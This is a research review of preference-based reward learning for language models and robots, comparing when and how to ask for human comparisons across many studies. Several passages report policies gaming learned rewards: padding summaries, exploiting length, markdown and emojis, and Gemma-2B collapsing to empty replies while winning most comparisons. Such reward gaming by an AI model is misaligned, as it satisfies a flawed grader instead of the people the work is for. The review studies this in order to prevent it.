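Suppose the true reward of a summary with x sentences is 10x − x², so that five sentences are best. The starting policy writes one to three sentences, which earn 9, 16 and 21. A simple reward model that assigns a fixed value to each sentence will learn from people's comparisons that longer is better. The policy trained on it then writes longer summaries. The true reward rises to 25 at five sentences and falls back to 9 at nine, while the predicted reward keeps rising. Even a million more comparisons of short summaries wouldn't prevent this overoptimisation, because among short summaries longer is better.

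Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this argument more generally in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. More labels on the starting policy's responses bring the reward model closer to the best fit for those responses. But after the first policy update, training needs the best fit for the current policy's responses, which is generally different. Standard training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training time.

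The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. A large neural network is far more flexible than a model that gives each sentence a fixed value, but it can also be wrong about unusual responses because it is trained on a finite number of labels.

Optimisation makes matters worse because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose all responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The predicted reward of the top-scoring response will then be too high by about 1.8 on average if it is chosen from 16 responses, and by about 3.2 if it is chosen from 1,000. Having plenty of labels on similar responses reduces the errors and therefore the overestimate. In language models, the overrated features are often superficial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia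 and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

### Collecting every label at the start

The 2017 experiments already showed the effect. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, and in one variant they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. This variant used about as many labels as the full method, 700 for the simulated robots and about 5,000 for the Atari games. A program supplied the answers and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the answers contained no human error.

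When Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback only at the start of training, the agent did poorly. They explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly. A likely reason is that an untrained agent misses most balls, so early clips show many lost points and few won ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent is learning.

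The experiment isolates the effect of label timing. A separate variant tested whether carefully chosen queries are better than random ones.

Ackermann and colleagues found a similar plateau in language models, where standard training levelled off well short of what the labels could support. A model with one billion parameters wrote 278,496 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a reward model with eight billion parameters labelled them in place of people. Because the reward model could score any response, the researchers could measure the "true" reward throughout. After standard training on these labels, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Training on the same labels with the correction described below raised the win rate to 73.6%.

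### Questions about old behaviour

Many robot-learning methods keep a store of past experience and draw their queries from all of it. Hu, Li and colleagues argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this wastes answers. In their illustration, a robot is trying to pick up blocks, but the person is asked about avoiding harm to humans. The answer may improve the reward model overall, yet the robot still doesn't know how to grasp a block.

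They demonstrated the problem on a simple task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal and has eight queries to spend. Both random selection and selection by disagreement often picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Their remedy is to draw queries at random from the most recent runs only, usually the last 10 instead of the last 100. They built this into a method called QPA and compared it with PEBBLE, a widely used method that selects queries by disagreement. A program answered the queries. The table gives average final scores, along with the score of an agent trained on the true reward:

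| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On the walking task, QPA did better with 60 queries than PEBBLE with 150. On the cheetah task, 40 extra queries helped neither method, so irrelevant questions can't be the only reason that progress levels off. The humanoid needed more answers, whichever method chose the questions. QPA also trains more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones, so the differences in the table are larger than query selection alone would produce. But adding only the recent-runs rule for choosing queries to PEBBLE improved it considerably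 on three tasks.

On two tasks with a four-legged robot, Hu and colleagues also saw QPA learn faster than the agent with the true reward at first, then stall once feedback stopped. In further runs where the simulated person kept answering throughout training, QPA often learned faster than that agent, and on one task it finished with a higher score. These runs used more answers in total, so it's unclear whether QPA benefited from getting answers later in training or just from getting more of them.

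A bound in the paper gives a reason to focus on current behaviour. If the reward model's average error is ε over the situations that the policy visits, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor and α is the error from estimating long-run value. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to 1. Errors in places that the policy never visits don't matter to this bound. However, they do matter to the question of whether a different policy would be better. Hu and colleagues tried drawing 20% or 50% of queries from the whole store, and results got worse. But the store contains only what the agent has already done, much of it early and clumsy, so this isn't a test of questions about promising new behaviour. The rule of Lindner and colleagues, which compares candidate policies, is aimed at those.

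### Telling a stall from convergence

A policy may level off because it has nothing left to gain or because the reward model no longer guides it well. The predicted reward can't distinguish these cases because it comes from the reward model itself. A more direct check is to draw a small batch of fresh response pairs from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred.

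Ackermann and colleagues use this measure of accuracy, with their large reward model replacing people. In a small example where the policy chooses points on a plane, accuracy started high but fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward improved and then got worse.

A person can make 200 comparisons of chatbot replies in about three hours. If the reward model agrees with the person on 60% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. This sample is large enough to detect a drop from 75% on earlier responses, but not from 65%.

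Low accuracy can mean that the reward model is at fault or that the responses are hard to tell apart. As a policy converges, its responses become more alike, and Huang and colleagues observed that reward models then often score them almost identically. Having a second person judge the same pairs helps to identify the cause. If the two people usually agree with each other but not with the reward model, they see a difference that its scores don't reflect. If they agree only about half the time, the responses are probably about equally good, or too hard to judge.

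A policy whose responses are all equally good may still not be the best available. In the Pong failure, one endless volley is as good as another, so people would judge every fresh pair a tie. The batch should therefore also compare the current policy's responses with responses from another source, such as an earlier version or a human. If the predicted reward has risen since an earlier version but people don't prefer the newer responses, the policy is overoptimising.

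The check uses queries, so a designer with a fixed budget has to set some aside for it. The designer can add the fresh labels to the training data afterwards, but they are no longer a fair test of a reward model trained on them.

### Getting more from old answers

Remedies that involve no further questions can make better use of the old answers and of a language model's general knowledge, but they add no information about the person.

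Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old labels. When they retrain the reward model, a labelled pair of responses a and b counts in proportion to

weight = [P_now(a) · P_now(b)] / [P_start(a) · P_start(b)]

where P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies would write each response. If both responses are twice as likely as before, the pair counts four times as much. With enough data, this gives the best fit for the current policy's responses. Retraining after every policy update would take too much computing, so they do it in two or three stages.

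The method needs old labels that resemble the new behaviour. If one in 100 of the starting policy's responses resembles what the current policy writes, one pair in 10,000 contains two such responses, or about 28 of the 278,496 pairs. The method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and offsetting a weight ten times as large takes about 100 times as many labels. In the summary-length example, reweighting summaries of one to three sentences cannot reveal that nine sentences are too many.

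To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights in their language model experiments by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become 22,000 times as likely then counts at most about 1% more, so the weights correct very little. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so that at each new stage it measured distance from the latest policy. In single runs, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method with three stages 71.7%. The new penalty alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement, without any change to the reward model. The original penalty probably caused part of the plateau in standard training by holding the policy back, although simply weakening it didn't do as well as the full method.

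The improvement seems solid. It also appeared in larger models, for instance from 64.9% to 79.8% with 6.9 billion parameters. It is less clear how much reweighting contributed, since the last four points are not much more than the variation between runs.

Huang and colleagues give the reward model an extra input: the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a response. At each training step, their method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains a small part of the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one more strongly. Accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. This test doesn't measure accuracy on the current policy's own responses, where overoptimisation is harmful.

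The hidden states seem to matter more than the self-made labels. With an eight-billion-parameter policy, standard training had a win rate of 30.2% on a chat benchmark. Updating the reward model on its own rankings without hidden states raised this to 31.8%, and the full method, which uses them, reached 38.2%. Huang and colleagues found that responses with similar hidden states tend to get similar preference labels, so the policy may already represent some of what people generally like.

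In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on its own scores. The model also predicts the average score for each prompt. Responses that score well above this average serve as good training examples, and those well below it serve as bad ones. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%.

Training on its own grades can help a reward model apply sound judgments more consistently to new text, but it can't reveal errors already in those grades. If the model wrongly rates nine-sentence summaries above five-sentence ones, it then trains on the longer summaries as good examples, which strengthens the mistake. Wang and colleagues present the policy as a source of difficult cases that expose the reward model's weaknesses. But such cases are most useful with correct labels, and here the labels come from the same reward model that has those weaknesses.

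### Keeping questions for later

New answers about current behaviour do add information about the person. The simplest way to get them is to spread a fixed budget over training. On the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 labels before training and about 5,000 during it, at a rate roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of video frames so far. The rate halves after five million frames and is down to one-eleventh at the end of training, after 50 million. This leaves about a quarter of the 5,000 labels for the second half. Early labels matter because an agent can get stuck with a bad policy if it trains on a reward model that has learned almost nothing. Later ones cover the situations that a better agent reaches. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old ones couldn't swamp the new.

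Real annotators don't follow such a schedule exactly. Christiano and colleagues attribute uneven progress on one robot task to a contractor who didn't keep to the usual timing. They also suggest that bursts of labelling can concentrate the answers on a narrow range of behaviour.

There is less evidence that a front-loaded schedule is better than even spacing. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask for ratings of single clips, often at first and then progressively less often. Without this schedule and without their rule for choosing clips, their method did about as well in two of three tasks. Competing methods, whose queries are normally evenly spaced, got worse when given the schedule. The Pong failure is a reason not to ask every question at the start, but even spacing also avoids that.

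When ratings are collected over a long period, people's standards also shift as the agent improves. Kharyal and colleagues therefore let the rating scale change. It starts with separate categories for several kinds of poor behaviour, which later merge into one.

A preset schedule can't respond to a stall. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) proposes SPARQ, a rule that times questions according to the robot's progress. The robot asks for help if its performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps, provided it has budget left and has waited long enough since its last question. The answer is a corrective action, which the robot carries out in place of its own.

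Muraleedharan and J H tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ, it always succeeded and used 13.2% of the query budget, about half of the 26.6% it used when it asked whenever it could. But an arm that asked at random moments also always succeeded, and it used 12.6%. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at any moment. The experiment therefore supports asking less often, but not using progress to decide when to ask.

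SPARQ also measures progress by a known reward and the distance to the cube. When the reward is hidden, the obvious substitute is the predicted reward, but it would reveal only some stalls. In the Pong failure, the predicted reward would probably level off once the agent stopped losing points, and the rule would trigger a question. During overoptimisation, the predicted reward keeps rising, so the rule would trigger no questions just when the reward model most needs correcting. The rule would also keep triggering questions after the policy had converged, because a converged policy no longer improves. Muraleedharan and J H suggest stopping the questions once the success rate is high enough, but that again requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the reward model.

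The designer could instead use small batches of fresh labels to check the reward model's accuracy at intervals, and collect a larger round of answers when it drops. Five checks of 200 comparisons each would use a fifth of a 5,000-comparison budget.

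## Measured gains and failures in robots and language models

Spreading the questions over training keeps a reward model up to date, and a good acquisition rule makes each answer more informative. Most experiments change both the timing of the questions and the acquisition rule, and often the training method as well, which makes it harder to tell which change produced a reported saving. In almost all the experiments below, a program or another language model answered the questions in place of people.

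### A tenfold saving and its sources

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving. They started from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model, and compared the offline, periodic and online designs with an information-directed one, which also chooses its questions. All four drew on the same 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt:

| Version | Who writes the responses | Which two the rater compares | When the models change |
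|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | A random pair | From scratch, every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | The current policy | A random pair out of 16 responses | Slightly, every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The pair out of 16 that the reward models disagree on most | Slightly, every 64 comparisons |

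The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It chose between responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the worse one. The same rater was used to measure the win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that it would choose the trained model's response over the starting model's.

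The information-directed version measures disagreement by the variance in the predictions of 100 small reward heads, and it checks all 120 possible pairs of sixteen responses. One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. Before any training, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection can easily use a label on two responses that mean the same thing.

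With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched offline training on 200,000, but the two differ in several ways. Comparing the offline and periodic versions comes closest to isolating the benefit of continuing feedback, because both train their models in the same way and differ mainly in which policy generated the responses. The periodic version did much better, so fresh responses help even without active selection of the questions.

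Moving from periodic to online training changes more than the timing of the questions. Besides updating the models in small steps, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to the signal that controls how strongly training reinforces a response. Without the nudge, their online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Part of the online version's advantage over the offline one therefore comes from a better training method.

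The last step, from the online to the information-directed version, mostly isolates the effect of how questions are chosen. Their reward models differ slightly in design, but the more elaborate design didn't improve the other versions. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and careful choice of questions each bring large gains. They plot the gap between the online and information-directed versions but don't quantify it, so the tenfold figure applies only to all the changes combined. None of the four versions controlled when questions were asked.

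They also predict that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. This figure is an extrapolation. To each method's results they fitted a curve for the win rate after n labels,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between methods. On such curves, the number of offline labels needed to match n labels of the other method grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340. The prediction also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected in the experiment.

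### Random pairs that did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares actively chosen pairs of responses with random ones and finds no consistent advantage for active choice. Both methods were online, with the current policy writing the responses, and used the same number of labels. The active method adapted only its choice of which pairs to label. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 labeled the pairs and judged the results.

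The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward, which is high for a response that is much more probable under the policy than under the starting model.

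The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with three training runs for each setting. Training on random pairs gave a higher average win rate than training on chosen pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Some differences were large, in both directions. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, one small model won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on chosen ones. With another model and judge, random pairs gave 55% and chosen pairs 76%.

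Choosing pairs also lengthened each cycle of asking and updating from 9 seconds to 181, or about 20 times as long. The extra time is hard to justify when another model supplies the labels immediately. If people needed a minute for each comparison, about three more minutes of computing per batch would hardly matter, but it would still have to improve the result.

The clearest benefit was protection against collapse. In one run, the weakest model, Gemma-2B, wrote shorter and shorter replies because a reward model trained for safety scored them higher. The average length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 and 12 percentage points under two of the judges when trained with random pairs, but its scores moved by less than half a point with chosen pairs. Results with random pairs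 varied so much between runs that a few collapses probably account for the average losses.

But the protection was unreliable. On general instructions, a three-billion-parameter model lost 9 points on average with actively chosen pairs and gained 1 with random pairs. With a different judge, two other models lost more than 9 points however the pairs were picked.

That a policy can answer every prompt with silence and still win 70% of its comparisons is a reason for caution about win rates in general. Asghari and colleagues also measured success with the rater that supplied their labels, and they report no separate test of ability. Their sample responses look sensible and don't suggest a similar collapse, but a policy could gain some of its win rate by learning the rater's quirks.

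The two studies also use different criteria for an informative question. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Entropy can be high simply because a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a poem. A large gap means that the policy already strongly favours one of the two responses. Neither step measures disagreement between plausible reward functions, as the 100 heads do. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this rule, the only one the study tested, than against choosing questions by uncertainty.

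### Deciding which prompts need an answer

Both of those studies use a fixed number of labels. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) lets the learner decide whether to ask about a prompt. If it doesn't ask, the learner labels a pair of responses itself.

For each prompt, the current policy generates 20 responses, and each of 20 reward heads selects the best one. The entropy of these selections measures how much the heads disagree about the prompt. Otsu's method, a standard way to separate light from dark areas in an image, then splits each batch of 128 prompts into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. The learner sends a pair of responses from each high-entropy prompt to the rater and labels the low-entropy pairs with the heads' average prediction. For the first eight batches, it sends a pair from every prompt to the rater because the heads start out random and their selections are not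 yet informative.

The learner's own labels train only the policy, so the reward heads don't learn from their own mistakes. In a check of 6,381 such labels, the rater agreed with 76.4%, so about a quarter were wrong even though the heads had mostly agreed on the prompt.

The rater was another reward model, which always preferred the response it scored higher. Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other online methods. Online DPO asks about two random responses to every prompt. COPO also asks about every prompt and rewards the policy for unusual responses. SEA, the closest rival, chooses its pairs with an ensemble and labels some of them itself, but doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts those are. The table gives each method's final score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with a fixed reference, after a correction for length. The number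 of answers used is in brackets:

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |

AERO did about as well as SEA or slightly better with 30% to 40% fewer answers. It used fewer than half as many answers as online DPO, but it also chooses its pairs more carefully, so that comparison mixes two kinds of adaptivity. On a harder test of the largest model, no method clearly improved on their shared starting model.

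Two further experiments show what the routing contributes. In the first, the learner asked about the same share of prompts as AERO but picked them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate at every budget tested for both. In the second, the learner always asked about the 46% of prompts with the highest disagreement, and its final win rate was practically the same as AERO's. Most of the benefit thus comes from ranking prompts by disagreement rather than from adapting the number of questions to each batch.

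The share itself may be much too high. In single runs with the one-billion-parameter model, asking about the top 15% of prompts used 10,400 answers and gave a win rate of 66.2%. Asking about 65% used 39,800 answers and gave 66.8%. AERO's automatic threshold used about 27,000 and reached about 64%. A two-point difference between single runs isn't conclusive, and the rater that supplied the labels also measured these win rates. Still, these results provide no evidence that nearly four times as many answers made the policy much better.

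AERO's threshold splits each batch into prompts with higher and lower disagreement among the heads, so it would select some prompts even if the heads agreed on nearly everything. In three runs, the learner sent at least 19% of the prompts in every batch to the rater. The rule chooses which prompts to send, but it doesn't account for the effort each answer takes or set a point at which to stop asking.

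AERO also needs more computing than online DPO. Three training runs took about 160 GPU-hours with AERO and 67 with online DPO, but AERO used 110,200 fewer answers. At the $1.30 per human label that Banerjee and colleagues estimate, those answers would cost about $143,000, far more than the extra 93 GPU-hours. Singhal and colleagues haven't tested whether AERO still needs fewer answers with human raters, who don't always give the same answer twice.

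### Informative questions and useful training pairs

A preference comparison can greatly improve a reward model and still be a poor training example for a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested this by comparing several selection rules on the same prompts and the same pool of responses from 30 language models. The only adaptive step was choosing one pair of responses per prompt, which a large language model then judged. The policy being trained generated none of the responses, so the test did not measure the benefit of using fresh responses from that policy.

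The researchers then used each finished set of about 60,000 pairs in two ways. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on it with DPO, and they trained a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Pair it picks | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
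| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | One response from a large model, one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

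For fine-tuning, the rules that selected pairs for uncertainty or for the best response both did worse than random selection. They tended to pair two strong responses, and a policy learns little from a preference between two good answers. The rules that selected for a large gap in quality did far better. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

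For reward models, by contrast, InfoMax did at least as well as random selection, although the difference of 0.019 falls just short of the 0.02 that the researchers count as meaningful. Random selection also did well, which they attribute to the variety of its pairs. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, so it benefits from questions whose answers are in doubt. DPO learns by imitating one response and moving away from another, so it benefits when the first is clearly better.

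This also helps explain why double Thompson sampling, which did best in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, does badly here. In the earlier work, the language model never changed. Human feedback improved only the reward model, which then picked the best of several responses, and comparing strong candidates is useful for that purpose.

DeltaQwen, the best rule for fine-tuning, collects no feedback. It pairs responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. A policy can therefore get most of the improvement on these tests by imitating a strong model and avoiding the habits of a weak one, without learning anything about a particular judge's preferences. DeltaQwen's pairs worked much less well for training a reward model and for fine-tuning with two alternatives to DPO, while the two rules that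 select for large gaps stayed near the top with all three training methods.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reduces only the number of labels needed. All 30 models still had to respond to every prompt before a rule could choose among the responses, and for the experiments the judge scored them in advance.

### Robot tasks with a few hundred answers

In robot control, the budgets are smaller and the candidates are short clips of movement, many of which show nothing of interest. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to choose more useful clips on a simulated robot arm that had to open doors and windows, turn locks and press a handle. The method draws many random pairs of clips, keeps the 30% with the most movement, and asks about those in which the arm's directions of movement differ most, which a person could compare easily.

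This choice of question doesn't depend on earlier answers, so it isn't adaptive in the sense used for the acquisition rules. The exploration is adaptive, because the robot gets a bonus for visiting places that appear often in the labelled clips but that it has seldom reached, which changes the behaviour that later questions are drawn from.

A program with access to the true reward answered every question correctly. After a million training steps, with 250 answers on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two, the better version of the method succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 53% to 70% for five competing methods. Ni and colleagues also compared results on the lock-turning task with 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 answers. Their method succeeded nearly every time with 250, while the others needed 1,000 or more, so Ni and colleagues report that it needs at most a quarter as many answers.

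That saving again combines two changes, the choice of clips and the exploration bonus. With either one alone, the method still beat the one it was built on, and it learned fastest with both. The choice of clips accounted for most of the gain on the lock, and the exploration bonus for most of the gain on the handle. Four of the five competitors selected queries by entropy or by disagreement between reward models. The fifth, Hu and colleagues' QPA, selects queries at random from recent behaviour. None drew random pairs from the whole store of experience, so the comparison doesn't show how well simple random selection would have done.

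QPA's advantage over PEBBLE depends heavily on the task. Hu and colleagues found QPA much better than PEBBLE, which selects its queries without regard to the current policy, but here both ended at an average of 53%. QPA did better at pressing the handle (80% against 42%) and worse at closing the window (26% against 60%).

Ni and colleagues then retrained the policies for four tasks in a simulation matched to a real robot arm and ran each policy 20 times on the arm. Their method opened a real door in 85% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best competing method. This shows that the learned behaviour carries over to a real machine, although the answers used in training still came from a program.

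Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found much less benefit from choosing which questions to ask. Their agents learn from several teachers with conflicting aims, such as one who wants a simulated cheetah to run fast and another who wants it to save energy. The method fits a separate reward model to each teacher and trains a set of policies that balance these aims differently. By default, it asks about random pairs of clips.

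In a separate test, the learner scored ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and asked scripted teachers about those its reward model was most uncertain about. These questions led to slightly better results throughout than the same number of random ones, but random questions still achieved most of the return. Clip length, which determines how much behaviour each answer covers, had a larger effect. With 300 questions per teacher, learning was faster at first with single moments and 35-step clips, but results with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

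Adikari and colleagues also ran the only experiment in this group with human answers. Two of the researchers acted as teachers and gave 200 answers each in under 30 minutes, an average of less than nine seconds per answer. The resulting policies produced visibly different movements depending on whose preferences they followed. The experiment shows the method can work with people, but it didn't compare ways of choosing questions.

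### A rule that loses to chance

In the examples so far, random selection has been competitive with rules that have little theory behind them. It can also beat mutual information, which has a much stronger theoretical basis. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied wearable robots that assist a person's movement. The learner must find out how each setting affects the wearer, such as how tiring it makes walking, and how much the wearer cares about each effect. To answer each question, the wearer tries a new setting for about two minutes and compares it with the previous one.

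The experiment used 30 simulated wearers whose preferences depended on eight outcomes. The choice of question was adaptive, and the baseline was a random setting. The table gives the number of questions before the reward model predicted preferences with 10% error, and the time this would take with a real person:

| Rule | Questions | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
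| Mutual information | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Boundary lookahead, the researchers' own rule, collects settings for which the learner can't yet predict whether the wearer would prefer them to the current one. For each possible question, it simulates the outcome and the answer, updates the learner's beliefs about both the body and the preferences, and calculates how much uncertainty about the whole collection would remain. It then selects the question expected to leave the least uncertainty. Plain mutual information scores a question only by what it reveals about that one comparison.

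With only a few outcomes, mutual information also needed fewer questions than random selection. As the number of outcomes grew, its advantage shrank, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that in a large space the reward functions in the posterior disagree most in regions where the learner has hardly any data. A rule that selects questions by disagreement then asks about remote cases. Random questions covered the space more evenly and gave the learner more information about how settings affect the body.

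The number of questions needed also depends heavily on the standard of success. The test gave equal weight to close and easy comparisons. When Park and Collins left out the pairs with small gaps in reward, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions, or less than two hours. When they used the learned reward to pick the best setting overall after 1,000 questions, boundary lookahead did about as well as mutual information. It had a clear advantage only when the learner had to choose again under new restrictions, as it would if the same person switched to a different device.

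### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold saving against offline training, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* gives both of its methods fresh responses, so its comparison doesn't measure the benefit of continuing feedback. A developer who collects all labels at the start can expect much more from either study's methods than one who already collects them online.

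The gain from active querying also depends on what share of the candidate questions would teach the learner something useful. If that share is s and a selection rule picks a useful question with probability p, each answer is worth, on average, p/s times as much as an answer to a random question. When one question in ten is useful, a rule that succeeds only half the time makes each answer five times as valuable, but when eight in ten are useful, even a perfect rule gains only 25%.

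Differences in the pool of candidate questions probably explain much of the difference between the robot studies. The arm barely moves in many of the clips that Ni and colleagues drew from, and removing those clips makes the average question much better. Adikari and colleagues drew their questions from an early exploration phase designed to reach as many different situations as possible, so a random pair was already likely to be useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses responses from 30 models of very different quality, so a selection rule can find pairs with large quality gaps. Responses from a single policy are more alike, which gives the rule less to choose from.

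*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes its result partly to the strength of modern language models. A model that is already helpful needs only a small adjustment, and almost any reasonable set of comparisons can provide it. The weakest model benefited most from actively chosen pairs, which fits this account. But Asghari and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter model was larger than any in that study and still gained from better questions, so a strong starting model can't be the whole explanation.

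The quality of the uncertainty estimate may better explain why some query rules worked and others failed. The rules that worked on language models used 20 or 100 reward heads and updated them as answers came in. The rule that failed to beat random pairs had no estimate of its uncertainty about the judge's preferences. Tests with simulated wearers show that even a proper posterior can mislead a learner when there are many dimensions and few answers.

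Errors in the answers can favour either active querying or its alternatives. In Park and Collins's simulations, noise increased the number of questions that every rule needed but made the relative advantage of the active rules larger, because mutual information avoids questions that the person would answer almost at random. Ni and colleagues found that 10% wrong answers sharply reduced success, while Adikari and colleagues' agents coped reasonably well with up to 15%. Budget size may explain the difference. When two options are close, reversing 10% of the answers at random means that the learner needs about 1.6 times as many answers for the same precision. That increase is easier to accommodate with the 3,900 answers per teacher that Adikari's team normally used than with 250.

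A simulated rater that makes no errors also makes any rule that selects near ties look more effective than it would be with human raters. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, the deterministic rater in the AERO experiments picks the better one every time, while a person who follows the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1 picks it 52.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues filter out pairs that their reward heads predict to be near ties, which should limit the problem, but the filter depends on those predictions. The simulated rater of Asghari and colleagues does make such errors, so their result is less affected, but all its answers come from one consistent set of preferences, which a group of human annotators would not share.

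## What a limited number of answers can and cannot establish

Comparisons show only differences in reward, and the size of those differences only if β is known, so even unlimited answers cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The level can matter, for example when people compare two-second clips of a cleaning robot that switches itself off when it has finished. A reward model that adds 0.5 per second to everything predicts the same choices as one that subtracts 0.5, because both clips last equally long. But the first model rewards the robot for taking longer to finish, while the second rewards it for finishing sooner. The designer has to set the level by hand or ask people to compare clips of different lengths.

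The scale of the reward matters when a learner weighs reward against something outside the reward model, such as the price of a question. If one unit of reward could be worth a cent or a hundred dollars, the learner can't tell whether an answer is worth a dollar. Including prices in the options helps. For example, Alice's choice of flight showed that avoiding a night in the air was worth more than $2 to her.

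### How quickly the possibilities shrink

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast answers narrow down a reward function. In its small gridworld, every cell is white or grey, and the reward function has two weights, one per colour. The simulated teacher makes no mistakes, so each comparison rules out the half of all weight pairs under which the rejected path would have been better. Doubling both weights changes none of the choices, so if each pair is drawn as an arrow on a disc, the pairs that still fit the answers form a wedge.

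They drew comparisons at random, with budgets from 1 to 20, and repeated each budget 100 times. The wedge was wide after one comparison and a sliver after 15 to 20. In a simplified calculation where every comparison cuts the disc at a random angle, an average share of 1/(n + 1) survives n comparisons, which is 17% after five, 9% after ten and 5% after twenty. A learner that could always halve what was left would have about a millionth left after twenty. In practice, the gridworld's paths limit which cuts are possible, and real answers contain errors.

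One demonstration narrowed the set of possible reward functions more than several comparisons did, because it contrasts the best action with every alternative at each step. Corrections and emergency stops soon stopped helping because they kept ruling out similar reward functions.

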